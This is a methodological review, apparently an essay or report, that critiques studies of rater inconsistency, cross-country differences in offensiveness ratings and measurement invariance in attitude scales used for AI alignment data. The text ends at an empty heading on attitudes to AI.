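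- **Constructed preferences** are judgments that people put together on the spot from whatever stands out. People choose differently when they hear of a "90% survival rate" than when they hear of a "10% mortality rate".
- **Measurement artifacts** come from faults in the rating process, such as a confusing task or a rater who did not read the reply.
- **Genuine preferences** are real attitudes, which should usually survive a repeated or reworded question, though some are not yet settled.

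In this scheme, an answer that changes when the same item is repeated suggests a non-attitude, and one that changes when the item is reworded suggests a constructed preference. The first inference is risky because, as the kidney study shows, people also waver when they care about both sides of a close decision.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated and reworded items in PluriHarms and in PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which raters could not see. The ratings measure quality rather than harm, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such a scale adds some noise to each person's scores.

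Neither dataset contains planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then scored how closely two lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. Pairs had to score at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if its two ratings differed by 15 points or more. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

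The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs it includes. In a robustness check at the same threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent, probably because the check included different replies to the same message, which may deserve different scores. Even among the original 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical replies.

### The 44 identical repeats

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. This left 44 pairs, whose ratings differed by an average of 35 points. One person rated the same friendly answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers read each case and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

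These cases show that large inconsistencies occur, but not how often. All 44 were selected because they were inconsistent, and the paper does not report how many identical repeats received similar scores. Only four concerned ethical or political questions, while 18 were greetings, thanks and similar exchanges.

The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues decided whether an answer was a non-attitude by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and they judged that nobody could about a greeting. All 18 generic exchanges were then classified as non-attitudes. They present this as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but it follows largely from how they sorted the cases.

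PRISM's design could also explain why a rater scored the same reply differently. In the first turn of a conversation, raters saw replies from up to four models together. A plain greeting might be the best reply shown in one conversation and the dullest in another, so a person who scored replies against each other could rate it differently each time.

From the second turn on, raters scored two replies from the same model together, so some of the "repeats" were probably two identical replies on the screen at once. One of the 44 cases began with the message "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled", which a person is unlikely to have typed in two separate conversations. Giving identical replies different scores at the same moment is odd, and may well be careless, but it doesn't show whether raters' opinions last.

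### Similar prompts with different meanings

The PluriHarms rate of 35.7% comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. One researcher judged whether the two prompts in each pair were equivalent and, if not, which was worse:

| Subject | How the second prompt differs | Expected rating of the second | Average, first | Average, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Asks only about the chief executive | Same | 6.2 | 6.2 |
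| Finding weaknesses in an app | Different professional wording | Same | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | Different technical wording | Same | 79.6 | 64.7 |
| Gaining children's trust online | Ages 14 to 16 instead of under 12 | Lower | 85.9 | 79.5 |
| School records | Asks for personal details, not only grades | Higher | 28.4 | 51.1 |
| Cruelty to a cat | More graphic | Higher | 68.2 | 74.2 |
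| Objects used for self-injury | No longer mentions avoiding the risks | Higher | 63.1 | 68.4 |

The researchers themselves say that four of the seven pairs are not equivalent. Yet the 35.7% inconsistency rate includes every difference of 15 points or more, even those in the expected direction. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies", a rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher. Without these cases, the rate is about 20%.

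A similarity score measures how much two texts have in common, but a small change in wording can greatly change how harmful a prompt is. PluriHarms makes this problem worse because it created versions of each prompt that kept the subject and varied the harm, then allowed up to two versions of the same prompt into the final set. The most similar pairs may well be ones designed to differ in harm.

The three pairs judged equivalent are a better test. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the most striking example, one rater gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. Raters as a group also found the first prompt worse, by an average of 15 points, whereas random inconsistencies between individual ratings would mostly have canceled out. The first prompt mentions ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximizing power output, which someone who knows little about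 reactors might take for an ordinary engineering goal. The wording influenced the ratings, possibly because it changed what people thought the user was asking for.

The app prompts are stronger evidence of unstable judgment. Their average scores were almost equal, yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. However, this is only one pair of prompts, and a rater could have trusted the "security researcher" in one more than the person "studying penetration testing" in the other.

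### Are strict raters more consistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent raters are more lenient. For this claim they used a different measure, which requires no repeated items. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as child harm and privacy, then calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the rater's scores

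A ratio of 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The correlation between a rater's average ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher than the other half.

But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity, and PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe ones. A rater who distinguishes between a worried parent's question about online predators and a predator's own question will have a high variance on child harm, while a rater who gives every prompt on the subject a 90 will look consistent. The second rater may hold a firm principle that AI systems should avoid the subject, so the correlation could partly reflect a difference in values.

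The scale's upper limit can also make strict raters look consistent. Suppose a rater scores five prompts about child harm at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five milder prompts on another theme at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The variance is 250 within the child-harm theme and 667 across all ten prompts, so the ratio is 0.38. A second rater perceives the same harm in each prompt but scores it 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100. The child-harm scores become 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, and the ratio falls to 0.17. The second rater seems more than twice as consistent because scores can't go above 100.

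This ceiling affects themes differently. The second rater's ratio for the milder theme rises from 0.38 to 0.53, because the ceiling reduces the overall variance but leaves the milder scores evenly spaced. Strict raters would therefore look more consistent on average only if enough of the themes were severe. The ceiling could explain part of the −0.65, but we can't tell how much without the results for each theme. Deliberately repeating prompts from the middle of the scale would largely avoid the problem.

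### The 18.6% of verdicts that change

To show that inconsistency can affect verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated groups of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

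The paper's summary states that removing inconsistent raters changes 18.6% of verdicts. That figure matches the sum of the two results (28 of 150), but removing the inconsistent half changes only 17 verdicts, or 11.3%. The summary also gives 13.2 points as the effect of filtering on the average rating, but that is the difference between the two halves' averages. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

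Using only the consistent half of the raters would change some verdicts even if every rating were stable, because that half gives higher scores, which moves some prompts from just below 50 to just above it. One way to test this would be to keep the stricter half of the raters regardless of consistency. If that changed as many verdicts, strictness alone could explain the result. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters by consistency would improve a trained model.

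### What instability could do to a group gap

If two groups give random answers equally often, the gap between their averages usually shrinks. Suppose the groups would average 70 and 60 without random answers. If a fifth of each group's answers are random and average 50, the group averages become 66 and 58, and the gap falls from 10 points to 8.

Random answers can create a gap between groups only if one group gives a larger share of them. If both groups would average 80 without random answers, but 10% of answers are random in one group and 40% in the other, the averages are 77 and 68. Someone could mistake that nine-point gap for a difference in values.

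Ghafouri and colleagues found that race, gender, sexuality, age, education, income and politics predicted almost none of the variation in their inconsistency ratio, and no trait had a clear effect. Unstable answers are therefore unlikely to explain group gaps, including those in other datasets if their raters behave similarly.

The result does not rule out moderate differences. The estimate for Black raters is 0.03 above the reference group's, with a 95% interval for the difference from about −0.05 to 0.11. The standard deviation of individual raters' underlying ratios is about 0.09, so a difference of 0.11 would be substantial. The analysis also shares the weaknesses of the ratio, in which careful distinctions can look like inconsistency.

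Planned repeats would give a more direct answer and add only a modest amount of work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 15 to 20 items per rater, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In a study like PluriHarms, researchers could then compare how much each group's answers change and check whether the gap between groups is the same the second time.

A gap that reappears could still come from different readings of the question. In PluriHarms, one rater might judge what the information could be used for, and another what the user seems to want it for. They would consistently disagree about an academic question on self-harm methods, even though each gave the same rating every time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repetition cannot detect this. They recommend interviews and tests for differential item functioning, since the cause affects whether developers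 should personalize the model or fix the question. Repetition can't identify a stable response style either, because a person who habitually gives high numbers will give them again.

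## Offensiveness ratings across countries: do moral values explain the gaps?

A rater who gives the same answer a week later may be acting on a value or repeating a habit. Researchers can test this by measuring people's values with a separate questionnaire and checking whether the answers predict their ratings. If people in two countries rate the same comments differently because they hold different values, the gap should shrink when researchers compare people whose values match.

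### Values as the link between country and rating

Statisticians call this a mediation test, because it treats values as the link through which country affects ratings. The analyst estimates how far apart the countries are on the values scale (a), and how much ratings rise with each point on that scale among people from the same country (b). The product of the two is the part of the gap that values account for. Whatever remains is the direct effect, c′:

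gap = a × b + c′

Suppose raters in country B rate comments 0.4 points more offensive than raters in country A do, and score half a point higher on concern for others. If each additional point of concern goes with a rating 0.2 points higher, the difference in concern accounts for 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points, a quarter of the gap.

The test can fail if the questionnaire and the ratings share a response style. Suppose values have no effect on ratings, but each rater has a habit of choosing higher or lower numbers, which adds the same amount to every answer on both. Within each country, the habit has a variance of 0.25, and real values and noise add another 0.25 to the variance of the questionnaire scores. The slope b is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5. If the habit adds 0.3 points more on average in country B, its scores and ratings are both 0.3 points higher. The test then wrongly attributes 0.3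 × 0.5 = 0.15 points, half of the gap in ratings, to values.

An unmeasured cause of both values and ratings biases the test in a similar way. People who have suffered abuse online may come to care more about protecting others, and may also recognize veiled insults that others miss. If their ratings are higher because they recognize more insults, the results will still make it look as if their concern for others raised them. In PluriHarms, raters with more experience of toxic behavior online did give higher harm ratings. The questionnaire must also measure values the same way in every country, which researchers have to test separately.

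A small a × b is also ambiguous, because the gap might come from response styles or from values that the questionnaire left out.

### Twenty-one countries and six moral foundations

The largest test of this kind on offensive language uses *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of offensiveness ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries. The team, mostly from Google, grouped the countries into eight regions, such as Latin America, Arab Culture and the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). The number of participants per country ranged from 43 in South Korea to 444 in India.

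The 4,554 items were English-language comments from two public collections by Jigsaw, a Google unit. Half were likely to divide raters, 40% mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion, and 10% expressed moral sentiments. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from 0 ("not offensive at all") to 4 ("extremely offensive"). At least three people in every region rated each comment.

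After the ratings, everyone filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 36 statements measure six kinds of moral concern. These are Care (avoiding harm to others), Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), Equality, Proportionality (rewards that match merit), Loyalty and Authority. Each person gets a score from 1 to 5 for each concern.

In a companion paper, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), the team analyzed the regional gaps. Average ratings were highest in Arab Culture (1.19) and Latin America (1.13) and lowest in the Sinosphere and Oceania (both 0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences remained when the team controlled for age, gender or socioeconomic status.

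Half the raters saw a definition of "extremely offensive" that stressed profanity and insults aimed at a person or group. The test statistic for regional differences was 15.2 with the definition and 19.0 without it, so the definition seems to have reduced the differences by about a fifth. Some of the gap between regions may therefore come from raters understanding "offensive" differently, though people can also interpret a definition in different ways.

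### How much the moral scores explain

All six moral scores differed between regions, but only Care and Purity significantly mediated the regional gaps, with estimated effects of −0.034 and −0.007 respectively. The signs presumably depend on which region was the baseline. Both effects would remain significant after correcting for testing six foundations. It is hard to calculate what share of the gap they explain because the description of the test does not specify which of the eight regions the figures compare.

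The paper also estimates that, among people from the same country, ratings were 0.14 points higher for each extra point of Care and 0.05 points higher for each extra point of Purity. The largest gap between regions is 0.39 points. For Care to explain all of it, the two regions would have to differ by 2.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale, yet most people everywhere scored high on Care. Purity could not explain the whole gap either, since even if everyone in one region scored 1 and everyone in the other scored 5, ratings would differ by only 0.2 points.

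Davani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that moral values matter far more than region or country, noting that individual differences account for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. But the 39.5% covers everything that makes one rater consistently stricter than another, including response style, and Care can explain only a little of it. The ratings have a standard deviation of roughly 1.3, so their variance is about 1.7. Even if Care scores had a standard deviation of a full point within countries, which is a lot for a score near the top of its scale, an effect of 0.14 rating points per point of Care would contribute only 0.14², or 0.02, to that variance. That is about 1% of the total, less than the 3.6% for country and region together. Noise in the questionnaire makes Care's true share somewhat larger, but probably not several times larger.

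They also argue that a person's own values matter more than the average values of their country. The country-level effect of Care was not significant (p = 0.087), but at 0.27 it was nearly twice the individual effect. With only 21 countries, the estimate is very imprecise (95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.58), so the data can't show which effect is larger. The country-level effect is also the more relevant one for explaining gaps between countries.

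Raters in China gave an average offensiveness rating below 0.6, while those in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged above 1.2. In the Sinosphere, people with higher Care and Purity scores gave lower offensiveness ratings, the reverse of the pattern in Arab Culture. When Davani and colleagues left China out, the mediated effect of Purity doubled to −0.015 and that of Care grew to −0.043. They suggest that the Chinese results could reflect national norms about language or an unusual pool of raters, two-thirds of whom were between 30 and 50.

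Some evidence suggests that the link with Care is more than a shared response style. A habit of choosing high numbers should raise all six moral scores and so make all six look like mediators, but only two did. Other explanations are harder to rule out. For example, the study controlled for age, gender and status, but not for experience of online abuse. People also answered the moral questions just after reading dozens of possibly offensive comments, which may have influenced their answers. Asking the moral questions first would have avoided this, but might have influenced the offensiveness ratings instead.

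### Comments that raters did not understand

All the comments were in English, although most of the countries are not mainly English-speaking. Raters had to report high proficiency in English but might still not know American slang or politics, so they could answer that they did not understand a comment. *D3CODE* breaks these answers down by region, gender and age, then excludes them from later analyses. The public data file records each of them as −1, which is lower than the rating for no offense, so including them in an average makes the comments seem less offensive than raters found them.

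Removing the answers of raters who say they don't understand a comment solves the problem only if people in every region are equally willing to say so. Suppose a comment contains an obscure insult that four out of ten raters in each of two regions miss, and everyone who understands it rates the comment 3. In one region, all four say they don't understand, and the average of the remaining ratings is 3. In the other, all four assume the comment is harmless and rate it 0, so the average is 1.8. This 1.2-point gap is larger than any gap between regions in the study, and it reflects neither different values nor a different use of the five-point scale.

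### Beliefs and toxicity ratings in the United States

An earlier American study found much stronger links, using beliefs closer to the content. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 people rate 15 posts from 1 to 5 for offensiveness and racism, then answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five contained harmless swearing, and five were in African American English, a group of dialects that toxicity classifiers often wrongly flag. The table shows how some of the beliefs correlated with offensiveness ratings:

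| Raters who scored higher on | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | +0.25 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | +0.17 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | +0.11 |

Traditionalists rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive than other raters did, and the swearing as more offensive. A general habit of rating high or rating low can't explain this, because it would shift both sets of ratings in the same direction. A preference for the ends of the scale could produce this pattern, but only if it were more common among traditionalists.

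People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive. This was the strongest correlation with those ratings (−0.51), but part of it may come from overlap between the scale and the posts. The scale measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and one of the posts played down anti-Black racism. Agreeing with such a statement in a questionnaire is nearly the same judgment as finding it inoffensive in a post. But people with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the dialect posts racist (a correlation of 0.09).

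Views of a particular group also predict ratings of posts about it. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, asked 857 American adults what they thought of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and liberals, and had them label seven posts mentioning each. For every point higher that people rated a group's intelligence on an eight-point scale, they labeled 3% more of the posts about it as hate speech, a difference of about 23% over the whole scale. Ratings of the group's warmth showed no clear link with the labels. If a tendency to give high ratings had caused the link with intelligence, warmth would probably have shown a similar link.

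### Reflecting on identity before rating

These studies measure beliefs and look for correlations, but one experiment tried to change what raters had in mind. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada to rate posts about immigration, religion or gender. Before rating, 60 of them read about a public dispute, such as a town hall meeting over housing for migrants, and discussed their own connection to the subject with a language model for up to five turns. The model turned the conversation into a short first-person story, which they could reread while rating. The other 44 went straight to rating the posts and disclosed their identity afterward.

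Those who had reflected gave higher harm ratings, averaging 3.12 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.78 in the control group (p = 0.029). They called 17.3% of the posts "clearly harmful", compared with 9.5% in the control group. They also considered their identity more relevant to the posts (3.35 compared with 2.94 out of 5).

The 0.34-point difference in harm ratings is close to the largest regional gap in D3CODE, which also uses a five-point scale. But the 30 posts were unusually sensitive to the raters' background. Munir and colleagues had them written without slurs or open calls for harm, and kept only those that someone with experience of the targeted group would plausibly read differently. They warn that the effects are therefore an upper bound on the effect reflection would have with ordinary hate speech.

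They argue that a rater's social position is less a fixed attribute than a state that a task can activate. On this view, reflection brings out knowledge that people already have but don't use when they sort posts quickly. The written explanations fit this account. In a sample of 240, people who had reflected based 51% of their judgments on personal experience, group membership or a familiar pattern of speech, compared with 21% in the control group. Some even used their experience to justify a lower rating.

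The reflection may also have induced the judgments, because people who have just spent several minutes discussing prejudice can guess that the researchers expect them to find some. Munir and colleagues reply that this pressure would have made the ratings more alike, but the ratings were more spread out after reflection. They measured spread by entropy, which is 0 bits when everyone gives the same answer and 2.32 bits when all five answers are equally common. Entropy averaged 2.05 bits per post after reflection and 1.88 without it.

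But uniform pressure can also increase the spread. Suppose 20 people rate a post, and 8 give it a 1, 6 a 2, 4 a 3, 2 a 4 and nobody a 5. The entropy is 1.85 bits. If half the people at each score raise their rating by one point to please the researchers, the entropy rises to 2.12 bits because the ratings cover more of the scale. The posts about gender are better evidence against uniform pressure, though only 24 people rated them. Reflection left their average rating almost unchanged (2.94 without it and 2.88 with it) but increased their entropy from 1.74 to 2.11 bits, so some raters must have become stricter and others more lenient.

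The control group had no conversation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of recalling one's own life from the effect of thinking about the topic for longer. A control conversation about the same dispute, without personal questions, would help. Researchers could also ask people to rate the posts again a week later without the story in front of them. If reflection reveals a judgment people already held, the new ratings should persist, and people should still endorse them after seeing both sets of ratings. If reflection induces the judgment, the ratings should move back toward the original ones.

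It may be wrong to assume that either set of ratings shows what people really think, because even a quick answer based on the wording alone depends on the circumstances. A study that compares groups can prompt one group to think about its identity more than another, for instance by recruiting some raters explicitly as members of a minority. The gap between the groups' ratings would then depend partly on how the raters were recruited.

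### What people ask for in their own words

Group differences also appear when there is no scale to use differently. The 1,500 participants in PRISM had written a few sentences each about how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these answers by the values they mention. The table shows some of the significant differences, in percentage points, after adjustment for other characteristics:

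| Respondents | Request | Difference | Share of everyone asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Friendliness and care | −12.5 | 23% |
| Men | Politeness | −5.6 | 22% |
| People with graduate or professional degrees | Truthfulness | +10.7 | 49% |
| People with graduate or professional degrees | Prudence | +11.9 | 18% |
| People with graduate or professional degrees | Politeness | −11.2 | 22% |
| Latin Americans | Truthfulness | −13.3 | 49% |
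| Germanic Europeans | Prudence | +21.4 | 18% |
| Nordic Europeans | Customization | +19.2 | 12% |

Differences in rating thresholds or a preference for extreme ratings can't produce these differences, but response styles can also affect open answers. People who write more will usually mention more values. If men wrote shorter answers, that could explain why they were less likely to ask for friendliness, politeness and creativity. Length is a less likely explanation for the most educated respondents, who asked for some things more often and others less often.

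The sizes of the differences are also uncertain. The 95% interval for Germanic Europeans runs from about 11 to 32 points. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had no hypotheses in advance. They used the same answers to choose which groups to compare and to estimate the differences, which makes the p-values too small. Two people who independently coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say the group differences may be artifacts of asking for spontaneous answers and might not reappear if people were asked about each value directly. People tend to write what is on their minds and may leave out things they take for granted.

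The answers closest to harm ratings concern safety restrictions on AI systems, which 11% of respondents mentioned. Of those respondents, 65% wanted restrictions, 23% opposed them and the rest had mixed feelings. Men in this group were about 26 percentage points less likely than women to be clearly in favor, but the difference was not significant when the analysis left out people with mixed feelings.

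People can also mean different things by the same word when they answer in free text. Almost half the respondents asked for truthfulness, but some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert consensus, and others wanted facts that they felt political correctness was suppressing. Two groups could therefore ask for truthfulness equally often and still want different answers from a chatbot.

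## Attitude scales across races and countries: can averages be compared?

The test of moral values in the D3CODE data relied on regional differences in average Care scores. Comparing these averages assumes that a score of 4 means the same amount of concern in Egypt as in Japan. Survey researchers check such assumptions with multigroup factor analysis, which fits one statistical model to several groups at once and tests which parts of the model are the same across groups.

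### Intercepts, loadings and three levels of invariance

The model treats each answer as a sum:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is what the questions have in common, such as concern for others. The loading is the amount by which the answer rises with each extra point of the trait. The intercept is the average answer among people whose trait is zero, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer. Analysts test for measurement invariance by making more and more of the model equal across groups:

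| Level | What must be equal in all groups | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which trait | Treating the trait as having the same structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Comparing relationships between traits |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Comparing average traits |

Suppose a question has a loading of 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in another. The same difference in the trait then moves the answer half as far in the second country, so the trait's relationships with other variables will seem weaker there. Equal loadings remove this problem, but the intercepts may still differ.

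Each added constraint makes the model fit a little worse, and analysts have to decide how much worse is acceptable. A chi-square test flags even trivial differences in large samples, so many analysts use the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which is 0 for one. *AI adoption and student success among EFL learners* gives the usual limits, which are a fall of at most 0.010 in CFI and a rise of at most 0.015 in RMSEA at each step. The model should already fit reasonably well before any constraints are added, with a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of at most 0.08.

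Answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree" are ordered categories, not quantities. A second version of the model therefore assumes a hidden continuous response, equal to loading × trait + error, and thresholds that divide it into the available answers. These thresholds replace the intercepts. *The assessment of psychopathology among traumatized refugees* compared five language groups and required equal loadings and equal thresholds across groups for comparing averages.

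### A false gap from one question

Suppose two groups have the same average trait and answer four questions on a five-point scale. Every loading is 0.8 and every intercept is 3.0, except that the fourth question has an intercept of 3.4 in group B, perhaps because a word in it sounds milder there. Group A averages 3.0 on the scale and group B averages (3.0 + 3.0 + 3.0 + 3.4)/4 = 3.1. The gap of 0.1 doesn't reflect a difference in the trait, but it will look convincing in a large survey. With 3,000 people per group and a standard deviation of 0.7, it is more than five times its standard error.

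A scalar test would detect the problem, because a difference in the trait can't raise one answer by 0.4 and leave the others unchanged. The analyst could then use partial invariance, letting the fourth intercept differ between the groups while keeping the other three equal. The estimated trait gap would then be zero, the correct value. *Psychometric properties of the Dresden Body Image Questionnaire* describes the usual procedure, which is to free the constraint that worsens the fit most and refit the model, repeating as needed. Like any choice of anchor items, this assumes that the questions left fixed are neutral. Group B's answers would be identical if its trait were 0.5 points higher and its intercepts on the first three questions were 0.4 lower.

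If all four intercepts were 0.4 higher in group B, the scalar test would not detect the difference, just as a DIF test does not detect a gap that is the same size on every item. The estimated trait gap would be 0.5 (0.4/0.8), although the groups' traits are the same.

### Parenting questions and authoritarianism

Political scientists in the United States often measure authoritarianism with four questions about raising children, each asking respondents to choose between two qualities in a child. Black Americans score higher than white Americans on this scale, yet they hold more egalitarian views on policy and lean more strongly toward the Democratic Party. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether the questions work the same way in both groups, using four surveys: the American National Election Studies (ANES) of 2008 and 2016, the 2008 Cooperative Campaign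 Analysis Project (CCAP) and a 2016 Nationscape survey.

Tests did not reject equal loadings for Black and white respondents in any of the four surveys (p between 0.096 and 0.714), but they rejected equal thresholds in all four (p of 0.001 or less). Zheng concludes that the two groups use the answer categories differently. In most of the surveys, Black respondents chose the authoritarian answer at lower levels of authoritarianism. In every survey except the 2008 CCAP, the racial gap shrank after the correction but did not disappear. Zheng shows the corrected gaps only in graphs, so their exact size is unclear.

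The thresholds for the 2008 ANES are in the appendix. Converted to percentages, they look like this:

| More important in a child | White | Black | Difference in threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for elders, over independence | 81% | 91% | −0.45 |
| Good manners, over curiosity | 71% | 90% | −0.74 |
| Obedience, over self-reliance | 57% | 84% | −0.82 |
| Being well-behaved, over being considerate | 41% | 63% | −0.55 |

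These thresholds appear to be each group's raw percentages converted to a different scale, because their standard errors match what that conversion would produce. If so, a lower threshold among Black respondents means only that more of them chose the answer, which higher authoritarianism would also explain. All four differences are negative. They average −0.64, and each is within 0.2 of that average. If the loadings are similar, only the small deviations from the average are evidence that particular questions work differently across groups. The shift common to all four questions could come from a difference in the trait, in the thresholds or in both.

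Response styles are an unlikely cause here, because a choice between obedience and self-reliance has no midpoint, no extremes and no statement to agree with. It is more plausible that groups understand the choices differently. Zheng suggests that respect for elders may express courtesy between generations rather than a preference for hierarchy, and that parents may value obedience because their children grow up in vulnerable circumstances.

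### Unrelated questions as anchors

To separate the trait from the thresholds, Zheng added four anchor items in each survey. These were deliberately unrelated to authoritarianism:

| Survey | Anchor items | Largest correlation between anchors | Loadings (white respondents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 ANES | Enjoying complex thought, believing people can change | 0.39 | 0.19 to 0.61 |
| 2008 CCAP | Relaxing easily, enjoying friends, keeping busy, staying calm | 0.33 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
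| 2016 ANES | Having many or strong opinions, being warm, being conventional | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.35 |
| 2016 Nationscape | Feelings toward Latino people, Asian people, Jewish people and the alt-right | 0.53 | 0.26 to 0.82 |

(The table ignores minus signs.)

Zheng considers the weak correlations an advantage, because they make the anchors independent reference points. But an anchor can reveal a difference in authoritarianism only to the extent that authoritarianism affects the answers to it. With a loading of 0.05, typical of the 2008 CCAP, a trait gap of half a standard deviation would move the anchor by only 0.025 standard deviations. To estimate the trait gap from the anchor, the model divides by the loading. If Black respondents found it easier to relax by 0.05 standard deviations, for whatever reason, that anchor would imply a trait gap of one standard deviation. A gap that large could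 arise by chance, because with 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.045 standard deviations on the anchor and therefore 0.9 on the trait.

The Nationscape anchors have the opposite problem. Three of them load more strongly than any of the parenting questions, whose loadings run from 0.51 to 0.61 among white respondents. The "authoritarianism" in that model is therefore largely coldness toward Latino, Asian and Jewish people. This also weakens another of Zheng's results, that the corrected scores show larger racial differences in policy attitudes than the ordinary scale does. One of the policies is immigration, and feelings about Latino people are likely to predict views on it.

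Anchors should also have equal thresholds, but when Zheng tested the anchors by themselves, they failed in three of the four surveys. Zheng replies that anchors need only equal loadings, but equal loadings give the groups a common unit without a common zero, so the trait gap is still undetermined, as it was in the ten-conversation example without an anchor. Zheng also writes earlier in the paper that at least one item must have both equal loadings and equal thresholds.

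The paper is also unclear about which items the model held fixed. The main text describes fixing the anchors and freeing the parenting questions, while an appendix describes the reverse. The 2016 ANES results fit the appendix better, because the thresholds for Black and white respondents are identical on three of the four parenting questions and different on all four anchors. If the parenting questions were fixed, the model assumed what the study set out to test.

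The method can work in simulations. When Zheng simulated a true gap of 0.2 and questions that worked differently in the two groups, the anchored model usually gave the most accurate estimate. But the simulated anchors were neutral by design and measured the trait well. According to the appendix, the model often failed to reach a stable solution when loadings were weak, and it consistently beat the ordinary scale when they exceeded 0.8. Only two of the 16 real anchors have loadings that high among white respondents, and both are feelings toward ethnic groups.

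Even the first step, configural invariance, is doubtful. A model that fits should have a chi-square close to its degrees of freedom, here 40. The chi-square was 49 in the 2016 ANES but 349, 2,849 and 3,002 in the other surveys. Zheng expects a worse fit because the anchors are not supposed to measure authoritarianism, but they are still used in the model as measures of it.

Black and white respondents answered the parenting questions differently, by as much as 27 percentage points in the 2008 ANES. The anchors do not show how much of that gap is due to a difference in authoritarianism. Questions about obedience and conformity outside the family would be better anchors, although they would need testing too.

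### Trust in scientists across 68 countries

Finding a few questions that work identically everywhere is even harder with dozens of countries. In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) reanalyzed a survey published by Cologna and colleagues in 2025, in which 69,534 people answered 12 questions about whether scientists are trustworthy. The questions form four groups, including benevolence and openness. Metric invariance held across the 68 countries and regions, but scalar invariance failed, and a partial invariance model did not reach a solution.

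Yang and Ma then tried alignment, a form of approximate invariance. Alignment lets all the intercepts differ between countries, rather than fixing some exactly, and then chooses the countries' averages so that most of the differences are close to zero and a few are large. Like the methods that find DIF without named anchors, it relies on most questions working in nearly the same way across countries. It gave usable results only for benevolence and openness.

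The new scores changed the rank of 62 of the 68 countries, by a median of three places and at most 15. It would be easy to blame this on faulty measurement in the original ranking, but two things had changed at once. The new scores were aligned, and they left out half the questions. Yang and Ma also report a ranking from the remaining six questions without alignment:

| Rankings compared | Countries that changed rank | Median change | Largest change |
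|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 questions, and six aligned | 62 | 3 | 15 |
| All 12 questions, and the same six unaligned | 62 | 3 | 15 |
| Six unaligned, and six aligned | 36 | 1 | 11 |

Most of the change came from dropping questions, and the same is true of a second result. In the original study, people with populist attitudes to science trusted scientists less, but this link was no longer significant with the aligned scores. The regression results differed significantly between the original scores and both six-question scores, but not between the two six-question scores. Alignment made little difference to the six questions on which it worked, though it may have mattered more for the other six, where it failed.

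*Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) advises reading countries' social liberalism scores only as a ranking, because earlier researchers had repeatedly rejected scalar invariance for questions on that subject. But even the ranking can be wrong. In the four-question example, group B would still rank above group A if B's true average were slightly lower than A's.

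### Attitudes to AI

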